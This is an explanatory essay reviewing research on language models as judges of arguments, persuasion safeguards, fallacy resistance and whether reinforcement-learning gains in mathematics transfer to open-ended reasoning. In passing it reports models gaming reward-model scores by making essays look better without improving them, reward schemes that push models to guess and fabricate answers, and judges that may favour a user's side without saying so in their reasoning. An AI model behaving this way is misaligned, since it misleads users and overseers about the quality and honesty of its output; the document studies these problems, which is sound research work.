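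*DeliberationBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring opinion. It tests whether talking with an AI changes people's views in the same direction as a deliberative poll, in which people study balanced material and discuss it with one another. This is a better standard than persuasion alone. However, the experiment varied the model and topic, not the number of sides people heard, so it can't isolate the effect of hearing a second case.

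A weaker safeguard is to tell readers what the AI is trying to do. In an experiment with 1,500 people, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its persuasive effect by about 6.8 points, while labeling it only as an AI made almost no difference. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also found that a short general warning gave some protection. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), where a model argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed, announcing the model's intent did not detectably reduce its effect. Perhaps a warning weakens good evidence against a false belief less than it weakens a one-sided case on a policy. If so, a warning has some of the benefits of a second case, but it doesn't give readers a reason to doubt any particular claim.

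The persuasion studies also give reason to doubt the reply. If readers are swayed by the number of claims and can't tell which are accurate, they may favor the longer case even when they see both. A tool that shows two cases should therefore keep them to a similar length and check the claims in each.

The larger difficulty is that a campaign has no reason to show readers its opponents' case. The reply works only where someone else decides what readers see, such as the maker of a reading tool, and that gives the toolmaker power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides have equal access to the best models, the companies that control those models can favor one side by choosing which positions the models will argue for. Paired prompts are well suited to detecting this, because a model that argues for only one side will fail them however good its arguments are.

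## Judging which of two arguments is stronger

A councillor who has read the strongest cases for and against closing the shopping street still has to decide which is stronger. An LLM judge, a language model that grades a text or chooses the better of two, could offer a verdict. Such a judge is harder to test than an error checker, because researchers first have to define "stronger" and then find a standard to compare the verdicts with.

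### What makes an argument good

In 2017, Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues drew on earlier theories of argument to define 15 dimensions of quality. Their scheme is now the most widely used, according to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025). It has three main dimensions:

- Logical quality, or cogency, depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it.
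- Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is the argument's power to persuade its audience. It depends on credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, suitable language and good arrangement.
- Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, is how much the argument helps people resolve a disagreement. It depends on whether the audience accepts the argument as a fair one to make, whether it moves the discussion forward and whether it answers counterarguments.

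These three, their 11 parts and a score for overall quality make 15.

An argument can do well on one dimension and badly on another. The shopkeeper's remark about a cousin's bankrupt shop is rhetorically effective but logically weak. The improved version is logically and dialectically stronger, though some readers may find it less moving.

Researchers have no answer key for argument quality, so they use human ratings as the standard, but even experts disagree a good deal. Three of the people who created the scheme scored a set of arguments from 1 to 3 on every dimension. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. Misunderstood instructions probably don't explain the disagreement, since the raters had helped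 write the definitions. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* points to differences in raters' experiences, personalities and values, which can affect even their judgements of logic.

### Turning comparisons into a ranking

People usually find it easier to choose between two arguments than to give each one a mark, and their choices are more consistent. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into a ranking. It gives each argument a score s and assumes that the chance of argument i beating argument j is

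> P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Two arguments with the same score each win half the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so a researcher can set one argument's score to 0 and measure the others from there.

Suppose people compare three arguments against closing the street. A is about shops' losses in the first year, B is about deliveries, and C is about the cousin's shop. Of 15 people who compare A with B, 10 choose A. Of 15 who compare B with C, 10 choose B. The odds are 2 to 1 both times, and a score difference of 0.69 produces those odds because e^0.69 is about 2. If C's score is set to 0, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.39. Nobody has compared A with C, but the model predicts that A would win 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% of the time, since e^1.39 is about 4 and e^0 is 1.

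This saves a lot of work in a large collection, but it assumes a single scale of strength exists. If 15 more people compared A with C and 10 of them chose C, each argument would have one win and one loss by the same margin. The model would give all three the same score, although every comparison had a clear favourite.

### How closely models match human judgements

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, applied this method to 12 models with publicly available weights and 7 billion to 104 billion parameters. They used 1,271 short arguments on 20 topics from an online debate site. Crowdworkers had compared 13,952 pairs on each of the three main dimensions, choosing the better argument or calling a tie. Each model judged the same pairs three times, and they used its majority verdict.

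The best judge, Llama-70B, agreed with the crowdworker 53% of the time, compared with 36% for random guessing and about 47% for always choosing the first argument. It did better on the ranking as a whole. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the human scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, while always choosing the first argument gave about 0.10. The results were nearly identical on all three dimensions, perhaps because the model, the crowdworkers or both were reacting to a general impression of each argument.

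Ocampo and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate, based on a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. Kappa normally corrects for chance, so a judge that always gives the same answer should score 0. In this study, always choosing the first argument scored between 0.41 and 0.44, so 0.49 is weaker evidence of agreement than it would normally be.

Using only one crowdworker's verdict per pair as the standard may also lower the scores. If a typical crowdworker gives the most common verdict 70% of the time, even a judge that always gives that verdict will match only 70% of the answers.

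*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) had a steadier standard. It used 631 speeches collected for IBM's Project Debater, each about 600 words long. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and various older programs produced the rest, some by stringing together arguments people had written.

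Of the 23 models that judged these speeches, several agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did badly. o3 was among the best reasoning models of the time, but it did badly relative to its general ability.

The better judge models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower marks. Qwen2.5-72B gave the expert debaters about 4 on average, as the human raters did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than the human raters gave them. GPT-2's speeches were rather incoherent, so the lower mark may be the better one, even though it counts as a departure from the human standard.

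### Recognising and resisting fallacies

Fallacies are more clearly defined than overall argument quality. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets. Most tasks were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 did best overall, but judging quality was its weakest skill, with an F1 of at most 0.48. Across the models, greater size improved quality judgments less than it improved the other kinds of analysis.

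Ajjour and colleagues looked more closely at three of the models. These were good at recognising personal attacks, scoring up to 0.87, and at choosing which of two unstated premises an argument relied on, scoring up to 0.91. They were much worse at naming fallacies. They scored between 0.21 and 0.51 when they had to say which of 13 fallacies a sentence contained, and between 0.03 and 0.13 when they had to find and name the fallacies in election debates.

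The lowest scores probably understate the models' ability. In tasks that require finding a passage, an answer counts only if it matches the passage in the answer key exactly. Some of the keys are also debatable. One item is an argument that objective right and wrong must exist, because otherwise people could not rule out torturing babies for fun. The answer key classifies it as an appeal to emotion. Llama-3.3-70b got no credit for calling it a false dilemma, which is a reasonable description of an argument that allows only two possibilities.

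A judge that can name a fallacy may still be persuaded by one. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Truth or Sophistry?* with LoFa, a set of 1,952 factual questions and 19,492 fallacious arguments for wrong answers. For example, one argument for silicon being the most abundant element in the Earth's crust is that sand is mostly silicon dioxide. The right answer is oxygen.

The test begins with the question alone and continues only if the model answers correctly. The model then sees the false claim without any argument, and the test stops if the model accepts it. Finally, the model faces up to three arguments that use the same type of fallacy and answers the question again after each one. Its resistance score is the share of the remaining cases in which it never switches to the wrong answer. An expression of uncertainty counts as resistance. These are some of the scores on one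 of the four sets of questions:

| Model | Equivocation | Appeal to authority | Circular reasoning | All ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 19% | 81% | 89% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 39% | 77% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92% | 74% | 97% | 90% |

Equivocation means using a word in two senses as if they were the same. Llama-3.1-405B was very vulnerable to it but resisted appeals to authority, while GPT-4 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Their overall scores are almost equal, so a single average would hide the difference. GPT-4 did better on the other three sets, with averages between 84% and 91%.

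The design does not show that the fallacies themselves caused the models to give in. The arguments also contained false facts that a language model had invented, so some models may have changed their answers because of this apparent evidence. A fairer comparison would include arguments that use the same invented facts without the fallacies.

The newest models in these four tests came out in April 2025, and most are older. Since then, models have gone from missing most of the planted errors in policy evaluations to finding nearly all of them, so current models would probably do better on these tests too. Better models would not fix the problems with the answer keys and the human ratings.

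### Judging with and without a reasoning trace

The cleanest way to test whether a reasoning trace helps is to run the same judge with reasoning on and off. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Is Not Free* with three small Qwen3 models on three standard tests, in which the judge chose the better of two answers to a prompt. Reasoning helped most when the answers were about mathematics or code. On questions of safety and general knowledge, it helped little and sometimes made the verdicts worse.

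Zhang and colleagues use individual cases to explain the difference. A trace helps when the judge has to check intermediate steps. It adds little when the better answer is obvious, and it can do harm when the judge starts weighing irrelevant considerations. Comparing two arguments about a shopping street involves some checking, but it also gives a judge many chances to consider side issues.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares Qwen3 models with and without reasoning, and reports that reasoning made the judges more accurate and less prone to several biases. Giving a judge seven worked examples instead of having it reason took 4.5 times as much computing and improved accuracy less than half as much. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that the benefit may shrink in stronger models. When judges had to give verdicts without an explanation,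 Qwen3-30B became much less consistent on hard items, but DeepSeek-V3 stayed as consistent or improved. Consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy, though, since a judge can repeat the same mistake.

ArgBench has results on arguments themselves. Ajjour and colleagues compared direct answers with answers to a prompt that asked the model to think step by step:

| Model | Judging quality: direct | Judging quality: step by step | Fallacies and premises: direct | Fallacies and premises: step by step |
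|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32b | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Mistral-22b | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

Thinking step by step made little difference to judgements of quality and usually made the models worse at identifying fallacies and unstated premises. The decline is surprising because those tasks seem closer to logic than judging quality does.

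Part of the explanation is that some models did not always finish. Qwen3-32b, a reasoning model, reached its output limit without answering on 76% of the quality items and 78% of the fallacy and premise items. In one item, a student asks for an A on a paper because they studied during their grandmother's funeral. The model considered the right label, appeal to emotion, early on, but then went through other fallacies until it reached the limit. Ajjour and colleagues gave unfinished items a random label and did not adjust the limit for each model, so a higher limit might have produced better scores. Even so, Qwen3-32b scored higher on quality with mostly random labels than when it answered directly.

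In the other tests, reasoning helped somewhat more. Sternlicht and colleagues asked judges to justify their marks in a sentence or two, which slightly improved most of the larger models and made some of the smaller ones worse. Shen and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4's resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 percentage points. The exception was the appeal to authority, where GPT-4 was already weakest and its resistance fell by about 2 points.

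Models trained by RLVR produce long traces, unlike GPT-4's short justifications, but o3's poor performance on debate speeches suggests that long traces don't guarantee good judgement either. Training a model specifically to judge may matter more. In *JudgeLRM* (2025), small models trained by reinforcement learning to act as judges outperformed R1 at judging.

### Verdicts that change for the wrong reasons

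A presentation flip is a change of verdict caused only by reversing the order of the two options. Ocampo and colleagues found that Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B tended to choose the second argument regardless of its content. Crowdworkers had preferred the second argument in about 40% of pairs, so the models matched many of their verdicts, but the resulting rankings were almost unrelated to the human ranking.

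Wording can have a similar effect. When Ajjour and colleagues asked Mistral-22b whether one argument was better or worse than another, its answer was "better" in 89% of 3,000 cases. The figure for Llama-3.3-70b was 49%, but it rose to 76% when the prompt included four worked examples.

Showing a judge each pair of arguments in both orders reveals which verdicts depend on the order. Suppose a judge sees a clear winner in 60 of 100 pairs and otherwise chooses whichever argument comes second. A researcher who shows each pair once gets 100 verdicts but can't tell which 40 were decided by order alone. Those 40 verdicts change when the order is reversed, so the researcher can count them as ties.

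Swapping the order of the arguments does not reveal a preference for length, because a judge that always picks the longer argument will pick it in either order. Sternlicht and colleagues cite earlier studies in which LLM judges favoured longer answers, gave too much weight to style and grammar, and preferred their own writing. To test for a length preference, a researcher can pad the losing argument with repetition and ask the judge again. The padding adds no reasons, so the verdict should stay the same.

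A preference for a familiar style is harder to isolate. Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and five of the strongest judges rated them above the expert debaters' speeches. The judges included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, so a preference for their own writing can't explain the whole result. GPT-4.1's speeches were organised into paragraphs, while the debaters' were transcripts of people talking, so the judges may have rewarded tidy prose more than better arguments. No human raters scored the new speeches, which leaves this possibility untested.

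Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found that frontier models judging debating systems often agreed strongly, partly because some belonged to the same model family, but their consensus did not reliably match the official labels. Ocampo and colleagues' results show a similar pattern among older models. Qwen2.5-72B's ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with Llama-70B's but only 0.46 with the human ranking.

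A judge may also favour its user's side. If the councillor mentions owning a shop, the model may favour the shopkeepers' case, and the experiments on political and ethical preferences suggest that the reason may not appear in its trace. To check for this, a tester can reverse the councillor's stated interest and see whether the verdict changes.

### What agreement with people establishes

Human ratings are a fairly good standard for rhetorical quality, because what matters there is whether people find an argument persuasive. They are much weaker evidence of logical quality, because whether a conclusion follows does not depend on how many crowdworkers think it does. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, listeners were barely more suspicious of a persuader that made more false claims. A judge that rewarded a confident tone and many claims might match human raters very well.

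High agreement therefore shows that a model can reproduce the raters' judgements, including their mistakes. That is useful for predicting how an audience will react, but less useful to the councillor, who could be misled by the same rhetoric as the raters and wants protection from it. Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, because the model, the raters or both may be wrong.

Testing the judge on pairs of arguments with a known difference in quality avoids part of this problem. A researcher could replace the evidence about similar towns in the case for the shops with vague remarks of the same length and tone, then check whether the judge preferred the original on logical grounds. *Learning From Revisions* (2021) finds such pairs in existing debates by comparing earlier and later versions of the same claim. But people may revise a claim only to make it clearer, so the later version is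 not always more logical.

Such tests can show that a judge detects a missing reason, but they cannot determine whether a sound argument about shops is stronger than a sound argument about clean air, because that also depends on how much shops and clean air matter. If six in ten raters care more about the shops, the average rating will favour the shopkeepers. If a judge is built to match that average, its scores will reflect the majority's priorities as well as the quality of the arguments.

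*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) examines contested questions without assuming that one answer is right. Suttle and Lillis used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges disagreed. Language models wrote arguments of varying quality for each side, and other models, including frontier ones, decided the cases. Suttle and Lillis then measured how much the verdicts depended on which advocate had argued each side.

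A good judge should fall between the two extremes on this measure. It should change its verdict sometimes, or it has in effect decided before hearing the arguments, but always following the more skilful advocate would mean ignoring the merits of the case. Earlier research cited by Suttle and Lillis found that larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. This resistance helps when the argument is a fallacy, as in LoFa, but on a contested question it could equally mean that the model is disregarding good arguments.

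## Whether gains in mathematics and code carry over

Reasoning models get much of their training from problems with answer keys, which appeal cases that divided the judges don't have. Whether that training helps them evaluate arguments depends on transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task from training on another. If RLVR produces a lot of transfer, practice at algebra could make a model better at critiquing essays. Developers will have to find a way to train on essays directly if there is little transfer.

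### Two predictions

In the forum question *Why not train reasoning models with RLHF*, a user called cbiddulph asked why so many people assumed that reasoning models could improve only at tasks with an objective standard of correctness. Developers already used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using scores from a reward model, and cbiddulph thought the same scores could be used to reinforce good reasoning traces. DeepSeek turned out to have done this for general requests in a late stage of R1's training. cbiddulph concluded that there was no strong reason to expect future models to be much worse at tasks with fuzzy criteria for success.

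Others expected large gains only where answers can be checked. McLaughin, in *The problem with reasoners*, argued that models like o1 "do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training". One piece of evidence was that o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o at personal writing and no better at editing text, although it cost six times as much. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* predicted systems that would be "narrowly superhuman" at abstract tasks whose answers are easy to verify.

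Both sides could be right, because cbiddulph's prediction doesn't need any transfer from mathematics. A reward model can score the fuzzy task itself. The main doubt is whether its scores are reliable. A model can raise an essay's score by making the essay look better without improving it, whereas presentation doesn't affect whether a sum is correct. The harder developers train a model on such scores, the more the scores are likely to diverge from quality, as when R1's reward for helpfulness rose while its programming got worse. A defender of the idea can reply that judging is often easier than doing, so someone who can tell good fiction from bad could become a better writer by practising alone for a year.

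### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Yin and colleagues tested both transfer from mathematics and direct training on fuzzy tasks. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had not been trained as a chat assistant, on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies were trained on competition mathematics, some on web questions with known answers, mostly in science and engineering, and some on ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

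The researchers tried both an automatic answer check and a reward model for mathematics and web questions. Chat requests have no right answer to check, so the researchers used only the reward model for those.

The main test of open-ended answers was Arena-Hard, a set of 500 requests. An LLM judge compared each answer with one by a 2023 version of GPT-4, in both orders. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons that the model wins, with clear wins and losses counting extra. Before training, the model scored 26.5. These are the scores afterwards:

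| Training prompts | Answer check | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | 65.9 | 73.7 |
| Chat requests | not possible | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with an answer check raised the score by 37.7 points, or 71% of the 52.9 points gained by training on chat. None of the mathematics problems asked for conversation, so the gain carried over from mathematics. Training on chat also improved mathematics. On MATH500, a test of competition problems, the chat-trained copy rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost level with the mathematics-trained copy's 79.8%, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. On the harder AIME, the mathematics-trained copy kept a small lead, at 14.3% against 11.7%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already capture a good deal about correctness and good reasoning.

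Adding more checkable questions did not close the gap in open-ended answers. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Switching to the reward model hardly helped on mathematics problems either, perhaps because two solutions to the same problem differ mainly in the answer. The largest gains came from combining a reward for the whole response with prompts that allow many different responses.

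Some of the 37.7 points probably have little to do with reasoning. Before training, 25.6% of the model's Arena-Hard answers reached the length limit, and such answers are unlikely to win. After training on mathematics, 3.2% did.

A second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, is a useful comparison because its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. Its score rose only from 26.0 to 27.2 after training on mathematics with an answer check, but to 45.9 after training on chat. The gain from mathematics was thus about 6% of the gain from chat, compared with 71% for the Qwen model. Llama also improved less at mathematics, from 43.6% to 46.8% on MATH500, so it had less to transfer. Even so, much of the apparent transfer in the Qwen model may be a base model learning to give complete, usable answers.

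Yin and colleagues also did not test the long reasoning traces that first raised hopes of transfer. They limited responses to 3,072 tokens during training and did not use the models' "thinking" mode. Their results therefore show the effects of different rewards, but gains might carry over more or less in a model that reasons at length.

### Preferred answers and sound arguments

Even a score of 79.4 on Arena-Hard would be weak evidence that a model can evaluate arguments, because the test records which answer a judge prefers. Many ordinary requests don't involve a conclusion that needs support. When one does, a judge may prefer an essay because it is clear and thorough, without noticing that a premise is missing.

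Yin and colleagues ruled out length and formatting as the explanation for the preference. After a statistical correction for both, the chat-trained copy still led the mathematics-trained copy by 77.0 to 62.8. But the judge and the reward model may both favor other features of an answer, since people's preferences probably shaped both of them. When a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared the same answers, the chat-trained copy scored 40.5 and the mathematics-trained copy scored 32.8, so the lead shrank from 15.2 points to 7.7.

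Neither Arena-Hard nor the study's other open-ended test uses pairs of arguments with a known difference in quality. Testing the copies on such pairs could show whether either had become better at judging arguments.

### Law, medicine and finance

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for transfer to subjects closer to those of policy papers. It compared 18 publicly available models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. On average, the trained models gained 2.9 percentage points on tests in the subjects they were trained on and lost 3.2 points on other tests. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on a group of tests in medicine, law, finance and fact verification.

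Individual models differ widely from the averages. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points on code and lost 23 elsewhere, while a version twice the size gained about 25 points on code and 24 elsewhere. Such models differ in their training data and methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a small model (1.5 billion parameters) that had learned by imitating R1, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 on the other tests combined. It improved on code but got worse on the group of tests that includes law and medicine.

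Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and code follow definite logical steps, while a legal or financial question may require interpreting a long document or weighing conflicting evidence. If this is right, gains in mathematics and code should carry over poorly to arguments in ordinary prose, which resemble the legal and financial questions.

This explanation does not easily account for the copy trained on knowledge-heavy subjects, which improved at mathematics but got worse at those subjects. Hu and colleagues suggest that the subjects are too varied for training on some to help with others. The tests may also be at fault. One of the starting models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored only 3.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test with the possible answers yes, no and maybe. Random guessing would score far higher, so the scoring probably rejected many answers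 because of their form. A change of a point or two on such a test is very weak evidence about medical reasoning.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion a month later in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. Many of the more than 20 models they examined had improved at mathematics without improving elsewhere. The training method best predicted whether gains carried over. Models trained by reinforcement learning tended to improve on other tasks too, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

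To check this, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in both ways. For imitation, they used correct solutions written by a larger model. Each figure below is an average over four tests:

| Tests | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

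Huan and colleagues give an average of 60.0 for other reasoning tasks after reinforcement learning, but the four scores they report average 51.0. The tasks that need little reasoning include answering questions in a conversation and following instructions.

Reinforcement learning also changed the model less than imitation did. Imitation shifted its choice of many words, including words irrelevant to the task, while reinforcement learning mostly affected logical words such as "but" and "so". This makes sense, because reinforcement learning strengthens responses the model already produces, while imitation pushes it towards another model's writing. So if a "reasoning model" disappoints, the cause may be imitation rather than RLVR.

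### Where the two studies agree

Hu and colleagues and Huan and colleagues both found that training on mathematics helps with code. Their results on medicine also differ less than their conclusions do. Huan and colleagues' model improved only from 37.6% to 40.2% on a test of healthcare knowledge. Most of its gain in other reasoning came from a planning test, where its score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The model trained by imitation reached 68.6% on the same test, so the original model may have been failing for a simple reason that almost any training would fix.

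The results conflict on tasks further from mathematics, where Huan and colleagues found a gain of 7.5 points and Hu and colleagues generally found none. The starting models probably explain part of the difference. Huan and colleagues began with a base model, which could gain a lot just by learning to answer properly, but Hu and colleagues' small model had already learned from R1. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 on everything else. Together with Yin and colleagues' results for the same model, this suggests that mathematics training still improves other skills, but only slightly, once a model already knows how to answer questions.

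Model size could be another reason, since Huan and colleagues' model had about nine times as many parameters. However, Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same families and found that the larger models' gains were even more concentrated in the subjects they were trained on.

All of these legal and medical tests have answer keys. They test whether a model can answer questions about what the law is, but not whether it can judge an argument about what the law should be. So there is even less evidence on contested questions than the disagreement between the two studies suggests.

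### Whether the training narrows a model's ideas

The 2026 essay *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* argues that RLVR might also make models worse at open-ended work. Its reasons are that RLVR may narrow the range of a model's ideas, teach it to guess instead of admitting uncertainty, and make its writing worse in ways that are hard to notice. The essay considers the writing problem the least important, since formulaic prose can still contain sound reasoning. It proposes that the best model for open-ended work may be an intermediate checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training.

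Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely, which makes other answers less likely. In mathematics, some researchers have found that a trained model does better than its base model when each has one attempt at a problem, but that the base model solves more problems when both have many. If the same happened with arguments, someone who asked a model a hundred times for objections to closing a shopping street might get the same four objections each time.

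The essay acknowledges that the mathematical finding is disputed, and Yin and colleagues' results show why the dispute is hard to settle. Their trained models stayed ahead of the base model over three years of the AIME combined. On the 2026 exam alone, however, the base model solved 11 of the 30 problems within 32 attempts and the mathematics-trained model solved 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

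RLVR is also only one cause of lost variety. By 2022, people had noticed the loss in models trained with RLHF, and later studies found it at every stage of training. Some of the loss is welcome because it comes from models giving fewer bad answers. Most measurements count differences in wording, so it is hard to tell from them whether a model produces fewer ideas or expresses the same ideas in fewer ways.

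The missing ideas may also be suppressed rather than lost. Users can recover some variety by sampling many answers and selecting the best, or by asking for several answers with a probability for each. How much they can recover is unknown, and some habits, such as a model's usual prose style, are hard to change with instructions.

Training with checkable rewards can make a model more creative, though the effect seems to depend on the model's size. Deshpande and Shivagunde (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, used such rewards to train models on creative association. A model with 8 billion parameters improved on eight of ten creativity tests and lost only a little in reasoning. Smaller versions, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, became better at reasoning but less creative. A developer who wants variety may therefore be able to reward it directly.

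### Why a model might learn to guess

The argument about guessing is stronger because it follows from how the reward is calculated. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing the right answer to a problem. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. The model should therefore guess even when its answer is almost certainly wrong.

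A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a wrong answer costs c points and the chance of being right is p, a guess earns on average

> p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

The expected score is above zero only if p, the model's probability of being right, is greater than c / (1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3 points, only when it is more than 75% sure.

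Some rewards encourage guessing over declining to answer. Yin and colleagues' checker for web questions gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −0.5 if it can't find a final answer. A model that declined to answer would probably receive −0.5, a lower score than for a wrong guess.

The essay cites OpenAI's o3 as evidence that models do learn to guess. The model made up answers to 33% of a set of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. The two models differ in more than the amount of RLVR, so the comparison can't establish the cause, but we would expect such an increase from the arithmetic.

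On contested questions, the greater worry is that a model will answer confidently when the right response is "it depends", "nobody knows" or "the question is confused". The essay suggests testing for this by asking, for example, "Which moral theory is correct?" or why Gödel proved arithmetic inconsistent (he did not).

### A test with saved copies

The essay does not recommend simply doing less RLVR, because this training may also give models abilities that researchers need, such as holding a long argument together, checking its steps and combining a large literature. It suggests that conceptual research might use two models, one with a wide range of ideas to make proposals and a more rigorous one to criticize them. According to the essay, forecasting will probably be easier to repair than philosophy, because researchers can compare a model's past probabilities with what happened and correct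 its overconfidence, while there is no similar record for philosophical claims.

The proposed test would compare copies of a model saved before and after each major kind of training. Outsiders could start with public model families that include base, instruction-trained and reasoning versions. They could test these models on forecasting questions that have since been resolved. They could also have each model answer a philosophical question many times and ask philosophers to grade its best answer. The philosophers would judge the reasoning more than the conclusion, checking whether it identifies a trap in the question, weighs alternatives and keeps track of uncertainty.

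Taking the best of many attempts is sensible because it credits a model that has good ideas only occasionally, but it depends on the philosophers recognising the best attempt. Clean comparisons will also be difficult because companies mix different kinds of training. For example, a copy saved before any reinforcement learning may still have been trained to imitate the traces of an earlier reasoning model. The proposal that an earlier copy would be the better philosopher is a reasonable but untested guess.

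### How often current models guess

Recent figures from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, help show whether heavily trained models must guess. The firm's AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge allows a model to admit that it doesn't know an answer. The test's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of them on which it guessed. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

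These rates are shares of the questions a model does not get right, not of all questions. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and has a rate of 50% gives 15 false answers. One that gets 40 right and has a rate of 20% gives 12, nearly as many. To compare how often models mislead their users, a reader needs both the rate and the number of right answers.

All four models have probably had extensive training on checkable problems, so a spread from 4% to 59% suggests that such training doesn't make frequent guessing inevitable. A developer may be able to offset the incentive to guess with a penalty for wrong answers or with later training. But the figures can't show whether RLVR increased guessing in any of the models, because that would require testing each model before and after RLVR. The companies also use different training methods, which they haven't fully published, and the models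 ran at different effort settings. The test also doesn't cover contested questions. A model that declines to guess someone's date of birth could still present a disputed moral theory as settled.

### A "growing chasm"

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They also call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

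The transfer experiments give some reason to expect such a gap, because training on checkable problems helps most with similar problems. But a "growing chasm" can appear even while models improve on open-ended work, if they improve faster on checkable problems. The size of the gap is also hard to measure, because a 10-point gain on a mathematics exam and a 10-point gain in a judge's preferences are not the same amount of progress.

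Some tasks also become verifiable. Researchers could score models on finding methodological errors in policy evaluations, which seems to call for judgement, once they had defined the errors in advance. The best models now find almost all of them. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a similar change in one research-reproduction task given to 12 models from a three-year period. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade automatically, so the task would have looked impossible to verify. Finer measurement showed steady progress long before any model succeeded.

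One task can't establish a general trend, but it shows how pass-or-fail scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden or hide it entirely. Partial credit would show more of the progress on open-ended work, but to grade an argument about closing a shopping street, someone would first have to decide what should earn credit.

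## Training models on the quality of arguments

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer, but an essay about closing a shopping street has no answer key. Developers can instead grade the essay against written criteria, use a reasoning model to score it, or train a model specifically to find flaws. In each case a language model does the grading, so training reinforces whatever that model rewards, even when its grades are wrong.

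### Writing a rubric for each question

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model on medical and scientific questions. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

> r = (w_1 × c_1 + ... + w_k × c_k) / (w_1 + ... + w_k)

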